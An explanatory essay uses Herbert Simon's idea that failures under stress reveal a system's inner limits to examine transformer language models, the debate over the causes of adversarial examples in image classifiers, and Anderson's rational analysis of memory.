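# What a Neural Network's Failures Under Stress Reveal About Its Internal Constraints

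## What did Herbert Simon claim, and what is inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network, a program built from a very large number of simple numerical operations whose settings come from training rather than from a programmer. It predicts how a text continues, and products such as ChatGPT and Claude use that ability to answer questions, write code and hold conversations. Researchers know the general wiring of these networks well but often cannot explain a particular answer. Correct answers help them less than one might expect. A model that completes "The square root of 4 is" with "2" gives the same answer as a pocket calculator, so the answer reflects arithmetic and reveals little about the model. Errors may be more informative, if they come from a limit in the network rather than from a confusing question or a mistake in the training text.

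Herbert Simon, who worked on organisations, economics, psychology and computing, developed this idea in lectures at MIT in 1968 and in the book that grew out of them, *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996). He wanted to explain how there can be a science of designed things when their designers could have built them differently.

### Inner and outer environment

Simon describes an artifact as a meeting point, or "interface", between two environments. The inner environment is the artifact's own substance and organisation, such as the gears and springs of a clock. The outer environment is the surroundings in which it operates. The artifact serves its purpose when the two suit each other. A clock that keeps time despite buffeting can serve as a ship's chronometer, while one that doesn't can still be used at home. The same sundial is more useful in Phoenix than in Boston, and useless in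 the Arctic winter. The definition also covers living things, since evolution adapts them to their surroundings.

The division is useful because the outer side alone is often enough for prediction. Someone who had never examined an Arctic animal could guess that many have white fur, without knowing anything about their pigments or genes. They would only need to know that the animals live in snow, are often hostile to one another, rely on sight, and are adapted by natural selection or something like it. Similarly, economists who know only that a firm maximises profit predict how its prices will change when the government taxes its products. They don't need a theory of who in the firm makes the decision or how. This sort of explanation is called a task-level account. It predicts a system's behaviour from the problem the system is adapted to solve, with minimal assumptions about what is inside.

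If the snow explains the colour of an animal's fur, the colour tells us very little about the rest of the animal. Simon concludes that things with quite different insides can do similar jobs in similar surroundings. Birds and aeroplanes both fly, dolphins and tuna both swim, and relays and transistors both switch. His most explicit example is a device that counts to one thousand. Whatever its parts, it needs at least a thousand distinct states, a way to stay in each of them and a way to step to the next. A ratchet wheel with a notch at every twenty minutes of arc meets the requirement, and so does a row of ten electrical switches that represents binary numbers. Someone who only watches the count go up to a thousand cannot tell which mechanism is producing it.

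### Where the inside shows through

Simon writes that the behavior of a well-designed system "takes on the shape of the task environment," but he immediately adds that no real mechanism can take on every shape. "Means for scratching diamonds" is a clear design goal, but there is no design until somebody finds a material hard enough. Designs often meet their goals only approximately, and where they fall short, the properties of the inner system "show through".

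Simon's first example comes from a 1919 patent for a motor controller on a planing machine. The bed of the machine slides back and forth, and at the end of each stroke a projection on the bed pushes a lever that reverses the motor. In ordinary running, the distance between the projections sets the pattern of the motor's movement, so we could learn about the bed from a record of that movement, but not about the motor. But the laws of mechanics and electromagnetism limit how quickly the motor can reverse, and a job could easily require it to reverse faster. The timing would then depend on the motor as well. His second example is a bridge, which under normal traffic serves simply as a fairly smooth, level surface. Only an overload reveals the physical properties of its materials. Both are cases of stress, which here means a demand beyond what the system can meet, so that its behaviour no longer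 simply follows the task.

Simon qualifies his claim in the motor passage, writing that we learn about "those aspects of the internal structure that were chiefly instrumental in limiting performance". Overloading a bridge gives us evidence about its strength but none about its paint. It also may not tell us much about the bridge's chemistry, since wood and iron members of equal strength might give way under the same load.

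The counter is a numerical example of the same point, although Simon does not take it this far. A wheel with a notch at every twenty minutes of arc has 1,080 notches, while ten switches have 1,024 settings. If the pulses continue past one thousand, the switches return to zero after 1,024 and the wheel after 1,080. The overrun therefore distinguishes two devices that looked identical in normal use. It reveals how many states each device has, because each runs out of them, but not whether the wheel is brass or steel.

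The argument is that a well-adapted system reaches its goal within some range of conditions. Within that range, the goal and the conditions largely determine what the system does. Many other mechanisms would do the same, so its behaviour there does not show which mechanism it has. Outside the range, its behaviour also depends on the inner properties that limit the range, so a failure is evidence about those properties but not about its other inner properties.

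The word "largely" is needed in that statement because Simon claims only that such predictions often succeed. He also concedes that normal operation reveals some information. The speed of a working computer, for instance, rules out certain slow components. Still, he places great weight on the failures. In a preface to the book, he says the empirical content of his theory of administration comes from the inability of people and organisations to adapt perfectly. *Models of Environment* (2016), a later commentary on his models of cognition, gives a reason to look for such limits. The inner architecture stays the same across many environments, so a constraint discovered in one helps explain behaviour in the others. Simon himself went on to apply the argument to human memory.

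### One sentence through a language model

Applying the argument to language models requires knowing what is inside them and which parts could run out. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next word. In the book's illustration, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The following parts compute those probabilities from the five words.

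A fixed procedure called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The network receives these numbers instead of letters. Most common English words are one token each, while text in other languages is cut into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that developers usually build the vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs of symbols in a body of text to compress it. Where the tokenizer cuts a word affects learning. *TokSuite* (2025) points out that if "dogs" becomes "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog" but has to combine it with the plural ending.

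The network is limited here by the information it receives. The number that stands for "thanks" doesn't contain the word's letters, so anything the network encodes about its spelling must come indirectly, from other text in which the spelling matters.

**The embedding.** Each token number selects one row from a large table. This row is a list of numbers called the token's embedding. The original transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) used lists of 512 numbers, according to an earlier draft of the same textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2025). The table gives "thanks" the same list wherever it occurs, so the model also needs information about position. In the simplest scheme, it learns a list for each position and adds it to the token's embedding. Other schemes use fixed sine and cosine waves, or encode the distance between two tokens.

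Two possible limits follow. One is capacity, because a fixed quantity of numbers at finite precision can hold only a limited amount of information. The other is uneven training. Jurafsky and Martin warn that learned embeddings for the furthest positions may be poor because few training texts are long enough to reach them.

**Attention.** At this stage the network has five lists of numbers, and none of them carries information about the other four words. Attention is the operation that mixes them. From the list at each position, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a shorter list. It compares the query at position i with the key at each available position j, turns the results into weights, and uses the weights to add up the values:

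αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, d is the length of a query or key, and the sums run over the positions up to and including i. A strong match between the query at "for" and the key at "thanks" would bring a large share of the value at "thanks" into the result. Several of these operations, called heads, run in parallel, each with its own settings, and the original transformer had eight.

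Attention can limit retrieval. The weights of each attention head add up to one, so giving more weight to one position leaves less for the others. In a long document, one relevant sentence competes with thousands of irrelevant words for that weight. Having several heads reduces the competition but doesn't eliminate it. The network also can't bypass attention, because no other part of it moves information between positions.

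The sums above stop at position i because of the causal mask, a rule that lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions. The mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Without the mask, the network could copy the next word during training instead of learning to predict it.

The mask lets information travel only from earlier positions to later ones. Jurafsky and Martin use the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", in which "it" refers to the chicken. If the last word were "wide", "it" would refer to the road. Because the deciding word comes after "it", no layer can use that word to settle the representation at "it". Only the position of "tired" or a later one can combine the two words. The mask also makes the first token of a text available to every position, but the last token only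 to itself.

**Layers.** A small feedforward network follows attention and processes each position separately. Attention, this network and some rescaling of the numbers make up one layer. A layer's output has the same length as its input, so developers can stack layers. A small version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 12 layers, and the large version has 96. The computer handles all positions within a layer at once, but it must run the layers in order.

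They can limit serial depth, the number of computation steps that must run one after another. A model with 96 layers applies all 96 both to "So long and thanks for" and to a long sum in which each line needs the result of the line before. Width does not obviously help with the sum, because the steps cannot run in parallel.

A **residual connection** carries the list of numbers at a position past a layer, so that the layer adds to the list rather than replacing it. In the lower layers, the list mostly represents the current token, and near the top it usually represents the next one. Residual connections can limit the network through crowding, because everything the layers add has to fit in a list of fixed length. They also carry whatever is already at a position upward by default, unless something cancels it, whereas information from other positions arrives only through attention.

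**Next-token prediction.** After the last layer, the network uses the list at the last position, here "for", to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. This completes one forward pass, a single run of the input through all the layers. The program then picks a token, perhaps "all", appends it to the text and runs the network again. In the illustration, the next pass gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

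The model also learned by predicting. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, at every position in a huge collection of text, and adjusts the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) to make that token more probable. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on more than 15 trillion tokens. This objective can limit what a model learns, because the adjustments reward whatever improves predictions of what follows but don't directly reward working out what came before.

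A **chain of thought** is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. For example, when asked how many slices there are in two 16-slice pizzas and two 8-slice pizzas, a model can write "2 x 16 = 32" and "2 x 8 = 16" before it answers 48. At first, users had to prompt models to write these steps, but developers now train models to write them by default.

In a forward pass, a result that first appears in layer 30 can feed layer 31, at the same position or a later one, but it cannot return to layer 1. A written token does return to layer 1, so each one gives the model another pass through all the layers. Chain of thought therefore loosens the limit on serial depth but introduces a narrower one. Because only tokens return, an intermediate result that the model does not manage to write down gets no second run through the lower layers.

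### Which side of the line

For a language model, the inner environment consists of the architecture (the number of layers, the width of the lists, attention with its mask, the residual connections and the position scheme), the numerical precision and the way training optimises the weights. The outer environment includes the training text, the training objective and the inputs the model receives in use. It also includes the stages that developers add after pretraining, which reward instruction-following, answers that people prefer and correct solutions to checkable problems.

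The weights are hard to classify as internal or external because they are inside the machine, but training fits them to what is outside. If a model repeats a wrong date from its training text, the date is in the weights, but the error reflects the text, just as the planing machine's movement follows the projections on the bed. Chain of thought is hard to classify for a different reason, because the network produces the steps and then receives them as input.

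One can argue that the tokenizer is inner, though this is disputed. It comes with the model, and a user who types letters and gets back a spelling mistake will reasonably blame the model. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) takes roughly this view: the tokenizer, architecture and maximum input length together fix the set of functions a model can realise, and training only moves within that set. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, likewise want developers to treat tokenization as a core modelling decision instead of a preprocessing step. In their view, switching to raw bytes would not settle the question, because the model would then have to process longer inputs and find the units of language itself. *TREX* (2026), a paper on tokenizers and their training data, cites a 2025 estimate that including or excluding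 one subword can change a model's probability for the corresponding string up to seventeenfold.

None of this quite settles the matter, because the outer environment has large effects on behaviour too. There is a decent case that the tokenizer belongs to the network's outer environment. Developers usually finish it before they train the network, and they fit it to a different goal, compression. The network's own objective is defined in terms of tokens, never letters. Simon's chapter also allows for such a device. He notes that a suitable transducer between the inner and outer environments would let his counter count anything, whatever the physical form of the incoming pulses. A tokenizer is a transducer of this kind, though it discards the spelling.

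Simon was flexible about where to draw the line between the inner and outer environments. In his chapter on economics he draws it at the entrepreneur's skin, which puts the entrepreneur's own factory in the outer environment. We can also choose where to draw it for a language model, as long as we state the choice. The tokenizer is inside if we describe the task coarsely, as "model the distribution of text", but outside if we describe it more finely, as "predict the next token, left to right, under this tokenizer". Whether an error was predictable from the task can depend on which description we use.

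Four failures of language models may reveal their internal constraints, as overloading a bridge reveals the properties of its materials. Researchers have tied errors in spelling and arithmetic to the way the tokenizer splits words and numbers. A model trained on a fact only in the direction from A to B can fail to answer a question that runs from B to A, which researchers call the reversal curse. Models also use the same information better or worse depending on where it appears in the input, which is called positional bias. On problems that need many steps done strictly in order, a model can fail when it has to answer at once but succeed when it can write the steps down.

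## When does a failure tell us something about the inside of a system?

Simon's motor and bridge are easy cases because we already know what limits them. With a mind or a neural network, we see only the failure and have to work out the limit. For that to succeed, four things need to be true:

1. The system is well adapted in its ordinary range, so it does the task properly when the demand is modest.
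2. As the demand grows, it exceeds one inner limit before it exceeds the others.
3. The errors vary with the quantity that this limit governs.
4. No feature of the task or the data varies along with that quantity.

Simon's argument needs all four premises, though he doesn't set it out this way. Suppose a man adds columns of numbers in his head and makes more mistakes as the columns get longer. We would like to conclude that he can hold only a few intermediate results in memory.

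A person who never learned to add properly will get even short columns of numbers wrong, and these mistakes reflect their schooling. Similarly, a language model that has seen hardly any Finnish will write bad Finnish whatever its architecture. Neither does the task well under ordinary conditions, so we can't find a limit by looking for the point where good performance ends.

Even if he adds well, his concentration might fail before his memory does. Longer columns take more time, so his errors would still rise with length, and we would wrongly blame his memory. Dictating the same columns more slowly would help separate the two explanations, because it adds time without adding numbers.

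If someone adding numbers in his head makes as many mistakes with five numbers as with fifty, a memory limit is a poor explanation. He may be misreading sevens as ones. If a memory limit is the cause, he should make few errors below the limit and many above it, rather than just more errors as the list grows. He should also make fewer errors when we relieve the limit, for example by giving him a pencil and paper.

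The last premise is probably the hardest to satisfy for a language model. If the long columns in our test also require more carrying, the carrying could explain the errors. Long sums are presumably also rarer than short ones in the training text. A model that fails on them may have too few layers to compute them, or it may just have been trained on too few of them.

When all four premises hold, we can conclude that something inside the system bounds this quantity at roughly this value. Many mechanisms could impose such a bound.

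### Simon's own case

In the third chapter of his book, Simon applied the argument to people. One of his examples is the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. Nobody solves it by trying all 3,628,800 ways to assign ten digits to ten letters. A better method is to start from the rightmost column, fix one letter at a time and abandon an assignment as soon as it leads to a contradiction. This cuts the search to 68 branches, and Simon thought ten minutes with pencil and paper would be enough.

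A solver who is comfortable with mathematics can avoid nearly all the guessing. Since D is 5, T must be 0, and the 1 carried into the next column makes R odd. The leftmost column shows that R is greater than 5, so it is 7 or 9. In the column beside it, O plus E gives O again, which is possible only if E is 0 or 9. T is already 0, so E is 9 and R is 7. The other letters follow in much the same way, and the sum is 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970.

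Once people have chosen one of these methods, the puzzle largely determines what they do next, so we learn more about them from their mistakes than from their correct steps. Simon reports that they lose their place and forget which digits they have assigned and which assignments were provisional. Any machine would have the same trouble if it could hold only a few items in short-term memory and had no time to move them to permanent storage.

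Another example is a guessing game that psychologists call concept attainment. An experimenter shows a series of cards whose designs vary in features such as shape, colour and size, each with two possible values. The hidden rule is a single value, such as "yellow". The player says whether each card fits the rule, and the experimenter says whether the player is right. Each answer eliminates about half of the remaining rules. With eight features there are sixteen possible rules, so a player who makes perfect use of the answers needs about five cards. Doubling the number of features adds only about one more card.

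In practice people need many more cards than that. They typically have about four seconds for each card and no paper. Simon attributes the gap partly to memory. He predicts that people who learn the efficient method will be able to use it without paper if they have twenty or thirty seconds per card, but will fail if they have only four. This is the right kind of test for the third premise because it changes the load on memory without changing the cards, but Simon had not run it.

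### Seven chunks and eight seconds

Simon explains these errors with two numbers, both based on chunks. A chunk is the largest piece of the material that is already familiar to the person. "CAT" is one chunk for an English reader, while "QUV" is three. The first number is how many chunks people can hold in short-term memory, which is about seven if they only have to repeat them back and two if they do almost any other task in between, however simple. The second is how long it takes to fix a chunk in long-term memory, which is about eight seconds.

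The evidence for the eight seconds comes mostly from experiments in which people memorised nonsense syllables. Hermann Ebbinghaus tested himself in the nineteenth century, and Simon calculates that he needed ten to twelve seconds per syllable. College students in the 1930s took ten to fifteen. When experimenters showed the syllables twice as fast, the students needed about twice as many rounds and the total time hardly changed, so learning depended on time rather than repetitions. Simon complains that psychologists had overlooked this because they reported rounds instead of minutes.

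These figures are only roughly constant. Three chunks at eight seconds each would take twenty-four seconds, about twice what Ebbinghaus needed for a syllable. Simon claims only that the number is constant to within a factor of two. Known influences explain some of the variation. For instance, people learn unrelated short words in about a third of the time they need for the least meaningful syllables, which Simon's theory predicts because a familiar word has fewer chunks.

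Any one of these results could have another explanation. The letter puzzle might be confusing, and the syllables might be boring, but neither would explain why people forget a telephone number when someone interrupts them. The tasks have little in common apart from the person doing them, so a feature that distorts one result is unlikely to distort the others in the same way and by a similar amount. Agreement across unlike tasks is therefore the main evidence for an inner limit, and it supports the fourth premise even if we haven't thought of every possible confounding feature. Simon says the same few limits also appear in chess and theorem proving.

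Even when different tasks show the same limit, the agreement can mislead, because small numbers easily match by chance. In a 1956 paper, George Miller pointed out that the number seven turns up when people repeat digits, judge how many objects they see, and tell similar stimuli apart. Simon writes that a single limit behind all three is less plausible now than it was in 1956.

The chunk also makes the theory worryingly flexible. If somebody remembers ten items after an interruption, Simon can reply that they had recoded the items as two chunks, or had time to move some of them into long-term memory. Almost any result could be made to fit unless there was an independent way to identify a chunk. R. S. McLean and Lee Gregg, whose work Simon describes, found one. They asked people to learn 24 letters in scrambled order and showed the letters either singly or in groups of three to eight on a card.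 People who saw groups learned the list in about half the time. The timing of their recitation, especially backwards, showed that they had stored the list in short runs, which tended to match the cards or parts of them.

### Bounds and habits

Simon also warns that we may learn from these errors how much people can remember and how fast they work, but are unlikely to learn anything specific about the nervous system. Its details affect behaviour here only by "placing bounds on the possible." His account of short-term memory illustrates this. He gives its capacity as about seven items, but adds that psychologists would now describe it as the amount a person can rehearse in about two seconds. A limit of about seven short words can come from a fixed set of slots or from a trace that fades unless the person rehearses it, and these are quite different mechanisms.

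Simon also warns against mistaking a gap in people's education for a property of the human mind. Players in the card game seldom discover the efficient method, though almost anyone could learn it from a teacher, so a psychologist who tested only untaught players might make this mistake. Simon calls our knowledge of such behaviour "sociological in nature rather than psychological", because the behaviour depends on what people happen to learn in a particular society. He prefers to count the contents of long-term memory as part of the environment to which a person adapts. On that view, the facts and habits that training puts into a network's weights would belong to the outer environment too.

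It is hard to be sure that a limit is built in. The eight seconds a person needs to store new information, for example, turned out to depend partly on learning. Simon's third edition mentions growing evidence that experts can store new information in their own field in a second or two, because they already have a memory structure with places for it. The full eight seconds apply only when a person has to build new structure.

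### Measuring errors against an ideal

The failures so far have been obvious ones, such as losing one's place in a puzzle, but small departures from the best possible performance can also be evidence, even when the person is doing reasonably well. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, defends this approach with an example about cheating. Two students who give the same wrong answer to an exam question are more likely to have cheated than two who give the same right answer, because the latter may both have known it. For the same reason, errors are better evidence about minds than correct answers are.

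Researchers first calculate what an ideal performer would do and compare this with what people do. They then look for an inner constraint that would explain the difference, add it to the model and repeat the process. Fleig-Goldstein takes the pattern for this method from astronomy. Astronomers knew that Uranus was off course only because they could calculate where it should have been, and the discrepancy led them to Neptune in 1846. Repeating the process matters because one source of error can hide another. Astronomers could see the discrepancy clearly only after they had accounted for a subtle interaction between Jupiter and Saturn.

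Fleig-Goldstein's main psychological example is about sorting things into categories, such as insects that sting and insects that don't. An ideal learner would consider every possible way to group the insects seen so far and update the probability of each grouping after every new insect. This soon becomes too much work for anyone. People depart from the ideal in two ways. The order in which they see the examples affects their answers, although it shouldn't. Also, when the ideal learner gives a grouping a probability of 10%, about 10% of people choose it, although they would do better to choose the most probable one.

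Adam Sanborn and colleagues reproduced both departures with a program that keeps only one grouping at a time. After each new insect, the program draws its next grouping at random, with more probable groupings more likely to come up. Early draws constrain later ones, so the order of the insects matters. Different runs end with different groupings, roughly in proportion to their probability. Thomas Icard then found that a program that kept ten groupings performed only slightly better. He estimated that keeping a second grouping is worthwhile only if the extra effort amounts to less than 1–2% of what is at stake in the prediction. That may be why people seem to keep just one. Fleig-Goldstein describes this as speculative, and nobody has yet used the estimate to predict behaviour in other tasks.

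This approach assumes more than Simon did. He thought that people reason sensibly until they run out of time or memory, but don't necessarily make the best use of either. Fleig-Goldstein's method assumes that they do, or very nearly. This assumption allows precise predictions, so researchers can learn something about the constraint from the size and pattern of an error. The danger is that they will mistake an error in their ideal for a limit in the person. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a discrepancy almost always has many possible sources, including bad data, a poor choice of tasks, a wrong idea of what people are trying to achieve, and an ideal that the researchers calculated badly. People may also not be optimal in the sense that the method requires.

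### Do adversarial images reveal an inner limit?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a label, such as "dog", to a picture. Good classifiers are very accurate on ordinary photographs, but someone with access to the network can calculate a tiny change to the pixels that makes it confidently label the dog a cat, even though a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. They seem like an ideal case for Simon's argument, since the network works well until a specific change to its input makes it fail. Early explanations included faults in the network, such as overfitting (learning accidents of the training set) and the roughly linear way in which its units respond.

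Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. For a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

A feature is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the most damaging small change δ that the rules allow:

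E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

The shape of a dog's ears is normally a good guide to the label and hard for an attacker to reverse. A faint pattern in the pixels might also be a good guide to the label but be easy to reverse. Ordinary training rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it. If photographs contain many faint patterns like this, a network will learn them, and an attacker can then use them.

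To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, say of a dog, and picked another class, say cat. In one version they picked the class at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule, such as always picking cat for dogs. They altered the image very slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it a cat, then recorded "cat" as its correct label. To a person, the resulting images look normal but have the wrong labels. The researchers then trained a new classifier on them from scratch and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

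They did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and with Restricted ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The new classifiers had these accuracies on ordinary test images:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new labels at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed scheme | 43.7% | 64.4% |

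Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed scheme produces lower accuracy but is the more convincing test. Under it, pictures that look like dogs are all labeled "cat", so a classifier that learned from the visible shapes would call ordinary dogs cats and score close to zero. A classifier trained on these pictures can score 43.7% only if the tiny alterations contain patterns that distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs.

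If this is right, the attack doesn't satisfy the fourth premise, because it changes a feature of the data along with the pixels. The first premise is also a problem, because the network was well adapted to labelling pictures correctly by any means, but nobody trained it to ignore patterns that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because it is people who decide that two such pictures are the same. But the patterns may not be entirely foreign to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed the machine's label at rates well above chance for most of the adversarial images they saw.

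### Replies to the experiment

Several researchers replied in the online journal *Distill*. Gabriel Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) showed that the alterations can add a trace of robust features, which would explain part of the result with random labels. The fixed scheme avoids this objection because its robust features point to the wrong answer.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it too generalised to the original test images. He concluded that the relabelling experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, think this supports their view. If a model mislabels a horse on grass as a frog because it associates green with frogs, the next model learns the same association from that label, which helps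 it somewhat with real photographs of frogs.

Preetum Nakkiran's objection was more serious. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), he altered images so that they fooled one network while ten others, trained separately on the same task, still classified them correctly. These alterations fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the usual kind of attack. He repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed scheme, and a classifier trained on his altered images scored 2.5% on ordinary photographs, compared with 23.7% for one trained on the usual attacks. His alterations contained nothing useful for recognising cats or dogs, so they must have exploited flaws in one particular network.

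Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to find. The classifier had to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple rule solves this task and is very hard to fool. But a network trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a tiny alteration. The network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data, so in this case the vulnerability came from overfitting.

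Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They said they had never claimed that adversarial examples can't be bugs or that the dataset alone causes them, and they allowed that some architectures might learn the fragile patterns while others would not. This matters for Simon's argument because a pattern in the data does harm only if something about the network leads it to use that pattern. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, add that the patterns are useful to networks trained in the same general way but not to those with a different kind of training objective. The photographs alone therefore don't fully explain adversarial examples, although the objective is also part of the outer environment.

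### What researchers think now

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to separate the two kinds of adversarial example. They repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed scheme. With alterations like Nakkiran's, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, so the results on both sides of the earlier debate replicated.

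Crawford and colleagues train four more copies of a network from different random starting points and show them the altered image. If the copies also see a different class, the attack has probably used a pattern in the data. If their answers hardly change, it has found a weakness in the original network alone, which they call a bug. On an ordinary network, about 40% of successful attacks found bugs when each pixel could change by 3 steps out of 255, but only 0.2% did when each could change by 8.

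The two kinds also respond differently to remedies. A training method that looks for weights that still work after a small disturbance made bugs much rarer, but left the patterns in the data as easy to manipulate as before. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, helped with both. This difference is better evidence for two causes than the comparison with copies alone. The four copies share both an architecture and a dataset, so we can't tell from their agreement which is responsible. The transfer results that Ilyas and colleagues obtained with five different architectures help separate the two, but all five networks classified images.

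Crawford and colleagues call the theory of Ilyas and colleagues "widely accepted", though incomplete. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, say there is no widely accepted explanation and propose one based on an inner limit. A network often represents more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. The features have to overlap, so activating one also slightly activates others. An attacker can then alter the feature that matters by changing many irrelevant features that overlap with it. Gorton and Lewis think this is at least one cause and possibly the main one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) claims more modestly that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it. Correlations in the data also affect which features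 overlap, so this inner limit depends partly on the outer environment.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts. In an experiment on artificial data, where the researchers had chosen which features were fragile, adversarial training made the network drop exactly those features. The network then had fewer features to represent, so they overlapped less. Both accounts therefore predict that adversarial training will help, so its success doesn't favor either. A better test would keep the data fixed and give the network more neurons. If overlap is the cause, the network should become harder to fool, unless it uses the extra neurons to learn more features and they overlap as much as before.

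## What can be predicted about failures from the training task alone?

The dispute over adversarial examples was hard to settle partly because researchers proposed most of the explanations after seeing the failures. If they had first predicted which errors the photographs and the training objective should produce, they could have looked inside the network for the cause of any other errors. Psychologists have a method for making such predictions, though they disagree about how much it can explain.

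### Anderson's rational analysis

The psychologist John Anderson spent fifteen years building cognitive architectures, which are theories of the mind's fixed machinery. Supporters of an architecture usually pointed to an effect in human behaviour that it explained especially well. In *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, Anderson (1988) argued that we can learn very little about the mind's machinery from these effects, but a lot about the world people live in.

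Anderson's alternative, rational analysis, begins with a precise statement of the system's goal and a formal model of its environment. The theorist adds minimal assumptions about limits on computation, derives the optimal behaviour, and compares it with experimental results. If they do not match, the theorist revises the assumptions and repeats the process. Anderson treated optimality as a hypothesis to judge by its predictions, and did not want to justify it by appeal to evolution, which often fails to optimise.

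Memory was his main example. He compared it to a library search, in which a query never fully determines which book the reader wants. The best a memory system can do is estimate the probability p that each item is the right one and try the most probable items first. If missing the right item costs M and examining a wrong one costs W, the system should stop when

p · M < (1 − p) · W

If a miss is nine times as bad as a wasted look, for instance, the search should end once p falls below 0.1. Anderson estimated p from an item's past use with a statistical model of library loans, in which books differ in popularity and lose borrowers as they age. The resulting formula reproduced the way people get faster with practice and forget with time.

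Another of Anderson's examples bears directly on Simon's argument. People who have learned many facts about a lawyer take longer to recognise any one of them. Anderson's architecture had explained this by an inner limit on the activation each concept sends out, which leaves less for each fact when there are more of them. But if there are n facts about the lawyer, each is relevant with probability of about 1/n, so a well-designed memory should give each fact lower priority as n grows. In an earlier experiment, Anderson had separated the number of facts from their probability by testing some facts more often than others. Recognition time depended on the probability, so the slowdown was an adjustment to the statistics of the task rather than the result of a limited supply of activation.

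Anderson allowed that the brain might still make the adjustment through spreading activation, but he thought the explanation lay in the environment. In *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991), he extended the method to categorisation, causal inference and problem solving.

### Simon's objection

In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), Simon replied by comparing behavior to a gelatin dessert, whose shape depends on the mould and can't be predicted from the properties of gelatin. If people adapted perfectly to their environment, psychologists could study the environment and skip the experiments. Simon thought this worked only in very simple worlds, such as a choice between a $10 bill and a $1 bill, or in worlds with unusually convenient mathematics.

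His counterexample is a cook in Singapore. You can't predict her dinner tonight from a book on optimal nutrition, because it depends on what is in her refrigerator and which recipes she knows, and because she will settle for a dish that is good enough. Even in a small puzzle like the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves disks between pegs, different people use different strategies in identical circumstances, and those strategies can't all be optimal.

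Simon calls these missing facts "side conditions". They include a person's goals, knowledge and known alternatives, as well as limits on memory and calculation. He argues that an optimising theory's predictions depend as much on the side conditions as on the assumption of optimality. With the right side conditions, the theorist can often predict behaviour without that assumption. But nobody can work out the side conditions by reasoning alone, so psychologists have to find them by studying behaviour.

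Anderson's and Simon's positions are closer than the gelatin analogy makes them look. Anderson's method includes a step for computational effort, and his memory model counts the effort of examining a memory that turns out not to be needed. They disagree about whether a theorist can know in advance that minimal assumptions about computation will be enough. Anderson seems to be right about the facts about the lawyer. Simon is right about people who lose their place in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, since nothing in the puzzle implies that a solver will forget which digits are already assigned.

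Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, combine the two. They describe the problem as Anderson would, then specify which operations the mind can perform and what each one costs. The prediction is the method h that makes the best use of those operations:

best h = the h in H that maximises E[value of the result] − E[cost of running h]

Here H is the set of methods the system can run, and E is an average over what might happen. Suppose someone who wants to win at least $5 must choose among seven gambles. The second gamble always pays more than $5, so they take it without looking at the other five. This is irrational if looking takes no effort, but sensible if the effort of another look would outweigh the likely gain.

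The weakness of this compromise is that the theorist chooses both H and the costs. An inventive enough choice could make almost any mistake look optimal, much as a flexible definition of a chunk could rescue Simon's theory of memory. Lieder and Griffiths ask researchers to test and refine the model, but also let them stop while people still deviate substantially from it, if the researchers have made a reasonable attempt to model the constraints. How far such a prediction can be trusted therefore depends on the independent evidence for the costs.

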